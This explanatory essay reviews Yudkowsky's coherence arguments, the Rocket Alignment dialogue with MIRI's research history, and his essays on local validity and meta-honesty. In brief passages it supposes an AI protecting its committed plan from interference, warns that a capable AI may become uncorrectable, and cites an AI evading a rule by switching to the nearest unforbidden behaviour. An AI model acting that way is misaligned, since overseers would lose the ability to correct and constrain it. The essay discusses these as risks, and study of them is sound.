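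Some who replied to Shah accepted the logic but disputed its importance. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence still pushes a system towards having goals, even if it does not guarantee them. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considered only values that depend on the state of the world at some final time. This excludes the twitching robot's utility function, which depends on the whole history, but only by assuming that the agent cares about the final state. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page now lists Shah's essay with "entail" in its title instead of "imply", which suits the narrower point that coherence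 does not guarantee goals.

Other critics question the consistency rules themselves. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Dan H and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that any theorem shows what Yudkowsky and others had claimed. They objected mainly to completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent that cannot rank some options can still avoid sure losses, for instance by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Some readers answered that the theorems plainly exist and that the case against completeness was too weak. In his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson tries to defend completeness and the other usual axioms.

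*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, challenges the lesson of the Allais example. The person in that example loses two pennies only because they abandon their plan after the coin toss. Someone who decides on the $5 million gamble in advance and sticks to it pays only once and gets the gamble they paid for. The post credits this solution, called resolute choice, to the philosopher Edward McClennen. It is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example, but an AI that commits itself to the best overall plan may have as much reason to protect that plan from interference as an ordinary maximiser.

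In recent comments under Shah's essay, the argument has shifted to how developers train AI. A defender of the original claim wrote that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, would remove any tendency to go in circles. A critic agreed that this was a valid argument, and said Yudkowsky's side had usually left out its premise that the system cares about outcomes. The critic strongly expected powerful AI to care about little else. Shah also now thinks goal-directed AI is more likely than he did in 2018, because he has become more confident that deep reinforcement learning could produce very capable systems.

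Shah is right on the narrow point, because the theorems describe how a competent agent behaves if it already pursues outcomes. People have to study actual training to learn whether an AI system is such an agent.

### Aiming at the Moon without Newton

"The Rocket Alignment Problem" is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with MIRI. Newspaper writers in her world worry that evil spirits will take over "spaceplanes", while Beth worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, whoever launches it. Her visitor, Alfonso, thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer.

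Alfonso can't see what Beth's research has to do with any of this. Beth is trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. But anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. In the real world the answer is a one-line formula, √(gR), where g is the strength of gravity and R is the Earth's radius, which gives a speed of about 7.9 kilometres per second.

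The cannonball stands for tiling agents, which build successors they can trust, which build trustworthy successors in turn. A consistent mathematical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs can therefore easily trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but has difficulty trusting one that uses a system as strong as its own. Agents that built only successors they could easily trust would get weaker with each generation. MIRI did not expect real AI to work purely by proof, but studied the puzzle because it thought a researcher who understood self-improving AI ought to be able to solve it.

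In Beth's other project, "logical undiscreteness", she adds up ever smaller arrows to work out a rocket's position from its changing acceleration. She is working towards calculus. The parallel in AI research is logical uncertainty, or doubt about unproved mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π might sensibly give a 10% chance that it is 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, since it treats a reasoner as already knowing everything that follows from what it knows. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a method called logical induction that assigns sensible probabilities to such statements and improves them over time, though it is far too slow to use.

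Alfonso's phrase "Good Old-Fashioned Space Travel" is a joke about good old-fashioned AI, the nickname for programs built from hand-written logical rules, an approach many researchers considered a dead end. Beth's warning that steering fins may stop working high above the Earth probably stands for the fear that people will be unable to correct a sufficiently capable AI once it is running.

Beth's aim is to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, though Alfonso keeps assuming that she wants certainty. She tells him that no theorem will make her feel reassured. If a rocket were proven to reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, she says, it might make the real trip once somebody added steering jets. Even for a plan that seemed completely solid, she would put the chance of success at around 85% in the best conditions.

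She also uses mathematics because it lets people discover their mistakes. If one person claims that a design does something in a given situation, another can show that it doesn't. If the plan is vague, the designer can always reply that the rocket won't do *that*. This is also MIRI's best answer to the toolbox critics, because she is using mathematics to find out what the problem is before anyone can describe it properly.

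### Objections to the analogy

Readers know that Newton was right, so they know from the start that Beth is on the right track. The reviewer who called the dialogue a solid introduction also thought that it was unintentionally biased in MIRI's favour. Another reader, who was just learning about MIRI's research, became less convinced of its value, partly because they expected AI researchers to be much more competent than Alfonso. A defender replied that the dialogue was meant to illustrate the kind of difficulty MIRI saw in alignment, not to argue that MIRI was right about it. If so, the objection doesn't undermine the dialogue, but the dialogue also gives no evidence that AI lacks an equivalent of calculus.

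The dialogue also omits the reason for solving the problem in advance. Engineers could launch rockets, watch them miss and improve them. One reader wrote extra lines for Beth in which the first rocket to go high enough and miss destroys the Earth. A commenter on *contra strong coherence* later used the analogy to make a similar point, saying that once the rocket is in space it is too late. Defenders of the dialogue answered that Yudkowsky had argued for this elsewhere and that an analogy need not cover everything. One added that the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded. It did, but two uncrewed American probes, Ranger 3 and Ranger 5, had missed the Moon in 1962, and engineers learned from failures like these.

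The reviewer's most interesting criticism was that the Moon is too easy a target. Someone who understands how objects move in space knows nearly everything needed to aim at it, but a complete theory of how an ideal agent reasons would leave open what the agent should want and how to make it want that. The reviewer acknowledged that MIRI did work on this side of the problem, including the off switch, but doubted that the work would succeed. The analogy still makes agent foundations look closer to a full solution than it was.

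A later writer on LessWrong, sympathetic to MIRI, pointed out that the comparison also makes MIRI's reluctance to study existing AI look odd. Newton needed observations of how things move, and more data about cannonballs would not have hurt. The writer suggested that MIRI was more like someone who suspects that cooling coffee, pendulums and economies all obey one undiscovered theory, but has no time to study each in turn. This explains MIRI's choice better and shows how much it depended on such a theory existing.

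### What became of the research

In November 2018, seven weeks after the dialogue, MIRI's Nate Soares described the institute's new research directions and called their aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default, which left outsiders little to judge the work by.

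In December 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as MIRI's main effort. That programme was separate from agent foundations, which a smaller team continued.

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The agent foundations team left the institute later that year. By September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, they were calling for an international halt to superhuman AI development.

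Beth acknowledged to Alfonso that it is hard to know in advance which questions will matter. MIRI's change of course is mainly evidence that this mathematics was too slow for the time MIRI thought it had, and only weak evidence that the questions were wrong. Logical induction made one of those questions much clearer, but it has had no obvious effect on how developers try to make AI systems safe.

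## What rules of argument and honesty did he propose?

In *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018), Yudkowsky asked people to judge everyday arguments by looking for the step that goes wrong. Beth, in the rocket dialogue he published six months later, likes mathematics because it lets anyone point to such a step in a plan. Seven weeks after *Local Validity*, he published *Meta-Honesty* (2018), about when an honest person may lie. Neither essay is mainly about AI. He wrote in *Local Validity* that he had "no grand agenda" and only thought it would be nice if more of the basic rules of thinking were written down.

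### Checking one step at a time

A step in an argument is locally valid if it leads from true statements only to true statements. Inferring 2x = 2y from x = y is valid even if x does not in fact equal y, because the error was already in the premise. Inferring y = z from xy = xz is not valid. The conclusion is true if x = 2 and y and z are both 3, but if x = 0, y = 4 and z = 17, both products are zero, and the step leads from "0 = 0" to "4 = 17".

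Yudkowsky argues that to follow a proof, people must judge each step separately from the conclusion. He adds that they can learn surprising things from a proof if they trust the rules for steps more than their feelings about conclusions. As with law-thinking, the standard applies no matter who is arguing.

Yudkowsky thinks a bad argument for a true conclusion is still bad. Suppose somebody says that global warming is real because one day last summer was scorching. One listener who accepts global warming excuses the argument because the hot day was part of a worldwide pattern of record highs. Another rejects it because they would roll their eyes at anyone who cited one cold day as evidence against global warming. Yudkowsky says he would pay at least 5% more for a used car from the second listener.

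Hot days are slightly more common in a warming world, so one hot day is very weak evidence of warming and one cold day is very weak evidence against it. Someone who counts the hot days and explains away the cold ones will grow more confident whatever the weather, so nobody can learn anything about the climate from their confidence.

The essay applies the same test to a claim that matters to MIRI, that an AI able to improve itself might rapidly become far more capable. Some people reject this claim by arguing that "hypercomputation", computation beyond what any ordinary computer can do, is impossible. Yudkowsky wants even others who reject the claim to call this argument terrible.

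Good arguments can also lead to false conclusions, though he thinks this is much rarer. Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, argued carefully that the Earth had to be less than a hundred million years old. Yudkowsky blames Kelvin's ignorance of nuclear reactions. A commenter replied that Kelvin's bigger mistake was to ignore hot material circulating inside the Earth. This circulation brings up heat from deep down and keeps the crust warm for longer, so the planet can be far older than Kelvin concluded. On either account, Kelvin reasoned well from a false picture of the Earth, so checking his steps would not have revealed the error.

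Another commenter objected that relying purely on local validity won't get anyone far in chess, because a player who made only moves they could prove were best would hardly ever move. A reader replied that chess players do check single steps, for example by noticing that a move would let the opponent take their queen. Mathematicians likewise find proofs by intuition and then check them. Yudkowsky was asking people to give no weight to invalid arguments, not to stop using intuition.

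The objector accepted this but cautioned that many people can't say why they hold an intuition, so they make up a poor argument for it. Suppose a player intuitively gives 3 to 1 odds that a move is good, then raises them to 6 to 1 because of an argument. If the argument turns out to be worthless, they should go back to 3 to 1, not to even odds.

### Laws that bind both sides

The rest of the essay is about law, in a broad sense that includes the unwritten rules of a small community. Yudkowsky uses the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two parties can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating earns a party 2 more points whatever the other does, so both end up cheating, which is a bad Nash equilibrium.

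If each party gives up 0.1 points for a system that punishes cheats, any penalty above 2 points makes cooperation the better choice, and each party ends up with 2.9. The writer calculated the last row of the table from Yudkowsky's numbers.

| Situation | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| No law, and both cheat | 2 | 2 |
| The law punishes either party for cheating | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The law punishes only A, and B cheats | −0.1 | 4.9 |

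If the law punishes only one side, that side would be better off with no law and has good reason to bring it down. It has the same reason to attack a fair law if it wrongly believes that the law favours the other side. Yudkowsky therefore puts great weight on people's trust that the rules are the same for everyone.

His example from politics is Al Franken, a Democratic senator accused of sexual misconduct in 2017. Some Democrats thought Franken's behaviour was bad enough that he should leave the Senate, but feared Republicans would not discipline their own members and would end up controlling the Senate. Others found this horribly cynical. Yudkowsky thinks the two groups were talking about different functions of law. One is to enforce part of morality, and the other is to let people who disagree about morality cooperate. A party can consistently say that certain conduct is always wrong, and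 also that it won't punish its own senators until the other party does the same. But he warns against assuming the other side will refuse, because some Republican voters in Alabama had just stayed home and let a Democrat, Doug Jones, win a Senate seat.

Such rules have to be simple, or at least feel simple. People, unlike two superintelligent AIs, can't agree on a compromise full of detailed exceptions and check that each side is keeping to it. If the rules are complicated, people start to suspect that whoever applies them is considering who will benefit.

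One commenter saw surface similarities between fair laws and valid arguments but no deeper connection, and that seems right. A law is worth obeying partly because others obey it, whereas 4 does not equal 17 even if everyone else reasons badly. Yudkowsky says that an AI alone in a lifeless universe would still want to correct its biases, though it would have nobody to be fair to. A habit of mind links the two. People who can rule against a friend may find it easier to reject an ally's bad argument, but that psychological claim would need testing.

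### Were people fairer in the past?

Yudkowsky also claims that this habit is dying out. He calls the decline a "memetic collapse", meaning that people are failing to pass on good habits of thought, and he partly blames social media for showing each side little but the other's worst behaviour. The essay grew out of a remark by a potential juror in the trial of Martin Shkreli, a drug company executive: "I can be fair to one side but not the other." For contrast, he cites *Little Fuzzy*, a 1962 science fiction novel whose characters find nothing odd about a judge who cares only for the law. He also half-remembers a Chinese story about a general who forbade looting, then wept as he sentenced his own son to death for taking a peasant's straw hat.

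The evidence for these claims is thin, but the logic of valid steps and fair laws doesn't depend on them. One reader asked how Yudkowsky could mock "it was very hot yesterday" as an argument and then rely on a couple of stories. A defender replied that supporting such a claim would take far more space and that people may share beliefs without giving all their evidence, but agreed that it might help to mark such claims as undefended. The critic answered that stating a belief is fine, but that Yudkowsky had given bad reasons for his.

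The critic has the better case. Yudkowsky would surely not accept two old stories about corrupt judges as evidence that people have become fairer.

In December 2019 a LessWrong user asked whether there had been a memetic collapse. The only answer was that the reading level of the US president's State of the Union address had fallen a lot and that written sentences in general had become shorter. Shorter sentences don't show that politicians argue less fairly. Others suggested that writers now have a wider audience, and noted that the timing did not fit Yudkowsky's account very well.

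Yudkowsky also guessed in the essay that it would be safer to buy a used car from a random mathematician than from a random non-mathematician of equal IQ. He supposed that people with a strong sense of the rules of proof would often respect other rules too. He said he could be wrong and wanted to see a study, but not one that asked people to report their own crimes, because honest people might admit to more of them.

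A user asked in January 2020 how anyone could check this. One reply pointed to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had studied whether moral philosophers behave better than other people, using measures such as whether they return library books. Researchers can also test how honestly a group answers surveys by asking how many days a week people do something, and then whether they did it yesterday. If the average answer is two days a week, about 29% should say yes to the second question. A more sceptical reply was that a mathematician who sold cars would probably be very good at setting prices in his own favour. Nobody in the discussion produced a study of mathematicians that would test the guess.

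### The rule against saying false things

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky says he had long tried never to say anything literally false. He calls this rule the wizard's code, after the wizards in Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may hide the truth but never state a falsehood. The rule allows jokes, since the listener soon recognizes them as jokes. He valued the rule because it made him easier to believe, and because asking whether each sentence was true helped him notice small distortions in his own thinking.

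He had never recommended it to others, because it suits people who are quick with words. Asked "How are you?" on a bad day, he can say "Getting along", where another person might manage only "Fine" or an awkward silence. Several commenters thought he was worrying unnecessarily, because "Fine" there means only that the speaker doesn't need help.

The economist Robin Hanson had given him another reason for doubt by arguing that people treat their own norms as obvious and assume everyone else applies them the same way. A commenter recalled an example about immigrants who start companies in America. They have to learn that faking the accounts leads to prison, but that investors who ask who else is interested expect to hear "there's a lot of interest", even if there is none.

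Hanson had also drawn his attention to "The surprising costs of silence", a paper by the psychologist Emma Levine and colleagues about kind lies, which people tell to help the listener. In seven experiments with 3,883 participants, they found that speakers thought mostly about the downsides of deception for themselves, such as guilt over breaking a moral rule, while listeners cared more about whether it helped or harmed them. Speakers therefore often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie, and listeners often thought the opposite.

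Yudkowsky thought this suggested that the wizard's code might help his conscience more than it helped anyone he spoke to. He kept the code, and the findings don't require him to give it up, because speakers often have a better option than silence or a lie. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine discussed a medical technician who had kept quiet about an abnormal-looking kidney. Levine thought the technician could have truthfully said that the kidney did not look as expected and that a trusted physician would explain what came next.

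### Hiding a fugitive

Some situations leave no such option. Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hiding in his attic, and he thinks nearly every very honest person would too. The wizard's code therefore does not quite describe how he would act, and he wanted a rule that did.

In his main example, which is milder, he imagines that he spent last night hiding a marijuana seller from federal agents and that a friend asks what he was doing. He could try Glomarization, which means consistently refusing to confirm or deny. This works for a navy that never says which submarines carry nuclear weapons. But if he refuses to answer only after nights when he hid somebody, his friend can infer from the refusal that he did.

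Suppose, using invented numbers, that he hides a fugitive one night in a thousand. To disguise this, he also refuses to answer on one ordinary night in ten, chosen at random. A friend who hears a refusal should put the chance of a fugitive at about 1%, ten times higher than before the question. He could bring it back down to one in a thousand only by refusing every time. He has other possible secrets to protect, so he could hardly ever answer an ordinary question. Federal agents, who know nothing of his habits, would be suspicious anyway.

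So he lies and says that he stayed at home. Yudkowsky proposes a two-part rule for such occasions. A person should "be at least as honest as an unusually honest person" and, when asked under the code, should say frankly in which circumstances they would lie. They must never lie in that answer.

A friend who knows what Yudkowsky would lie about can still learn something when he says "I stayed at home". The friend can rule out the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, and a secret date, because he would have said, "Sorry, I can't tell you." The friend still can't tell whether he was hiding a fugitive, but knew beforehand that this is one of the few things he would lie about.

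The second part would be dangerous if people could use it to uncover facts. If a Gestapo officer asks whether someone is the kind of person who would lie about hiding Jews, answering "yes" invites a search, and answering "no" may be a lie that the code forbids. Yudkowsky therefore says that questions should stay general, and that anyone may decline one that comes too close to the facts. Innocent people should decline too, so that declining does not look like guilt. In a scene he imagines, Yudkowsky tells the officer that he would lie to assassins if he were hiding the Führer. The officer searches the attic anyway, but says he would have sent twice as many men if Yudkowsky had sworn that he would never lie.

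Yudkowsky insists that the code is "not an escape hatch" and that being open about lying does not make it acceptable. He says that before telling a lie, a person should ask whether they would publicly defend it as one that even an unusually honest person should tell, and whether they would defend it to someone who had never heard of meta-honesty.

Yudkowsky says that if he had robbed a bank during a brief mental breakdown and nobody knew, he would try hard not to lie about it, but might conceal it to protect his work. He would tell the people who needed to know whether they could trust him. People probably judge him more harshly for admitting this. In six later studies with 3,545 participants, psychologists found that people penalised a speaker who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted on that view, more than one who condemned all lying and then lied.

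Yudkowsky was unsure whether the idea would work. He feared that it was too subtle, and that people would remember it as permission to lie about anything they would admit to if asked in exactly the right words. He also worried that a rule people don't treat as absolute may have little influence on them. If the code failed in practice, he wanted to know so he could consider changing or withdrawing it.

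### Misleading people without lying

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases* (2019). Davis could hardly remember telling an outright lie, and thought most deception doesn't require one. In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a government institute wants to discredit a new alloy that has passed every test. It announces that a sudden crack "may be possible" after heavy use and that further study would be of value. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafts the statement checking whether each sentence is literally true, and finding each time that it is.

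Davis compares this to a familiar problem in AI alignment. If programmers forbid a happiness-maximising AI from giving people heroin, it may switch to cocaine, the nearest thing they haven't forbidden. Likewise, a person with strong reasons to deceive, whose only rule is not to lie, may become very good at misleading people while feeling honest.

Experiments by Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2025), in *Deceptive Communication*, give this some support, though the connection is this writer's own. Participants who could gain by deceiving someone were more willing to do it by staying silent, telling selective truths or feigning ignorance than by lying directly, even when they correctly believed that a lie would be more persuasive.

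Davis's criticism is stronger against the wizard's code than against meta-honesty. An unusually honest person would presumably not write the institute's statement, so the first part of Yudkowsky's rule already seems to forbid it. One reader pointed out that anyone who met the scientist could also ask whether he would mislead the public to please his employer. But people who read the statement in a newspaper can't question him, and the essay has little on how to recognise misleading truths. Davis admitted he had no better theory but doubted that "clever logic puzzles about implausibly sophisticated Nazis" would help.

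Ben Pace (2019), who had helped rebuild the site, reviewed *Meta-Honesty* more favourably but confirmed Yudkowsky's fear about subtlety. On first reading, he thought it allowed people to lie if they were open about it. He and his friends needed several readings to understand the rules about refusing to answer. Pace expected people to learn the word "meta-honesty" without the details, and then accuse each other of breaking rules they understood differently. He thought the idea valuable but not ready to be a community norm, and suggested that anyone invited to talk under the code should be free to ask for a conversation without the word.

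Messinger and Critch (2022) made a simpler proposal in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. They compare a person or organisation to an onion, in which each layer may hide what is inside but must not mislead people about it. Someone who says "I usually treat my health information as private" passes if the secret is gout and diabetes, but fails if it is a cocaine business.

This test directly addresses the misleading silences that bothered Davis, and people can understand it in one reading. It is less helpful to someone hiding a fugitive, who can't safely hint at what kind of secret they are keeping. Chana Messinger, one of the two writers, suspects that too much concern for integrity can sometimes reveal that a secret exists.

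### How others used the two essays

"Local validity" became part of LessWrong's vocabulary. One reviewer reported often linking to *Local Validity* as the standard reference for judging a step in an argument separately from its conclusion, and the site's FAQ linked to it by June 2019. "Elements of Rationalist Discourse" (2023), a list of proposed norms for discussion, cites both essays.

*Meta-Honesty* seems to have influenced individuals more than the group. One reviewer said it had affected their thinking about the integrity of LessWrong's own team. In November 2025 another user published "Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty", so at least one person kept to the idea for some time.

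In "A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning" (2023), Davis links to both essays and uses them against Yudkowsky, complaining at length that his public comments about gender and the meanings of words had misled readers without being strictly false. Davis was holding Yudkowsky to a stricter standard than the wizard's code, which permits such statements. Yudkowsky had invited this, since in the summary at the top of *Meta-Honesty* he asks people to be honest about when they would "lie or mislead".
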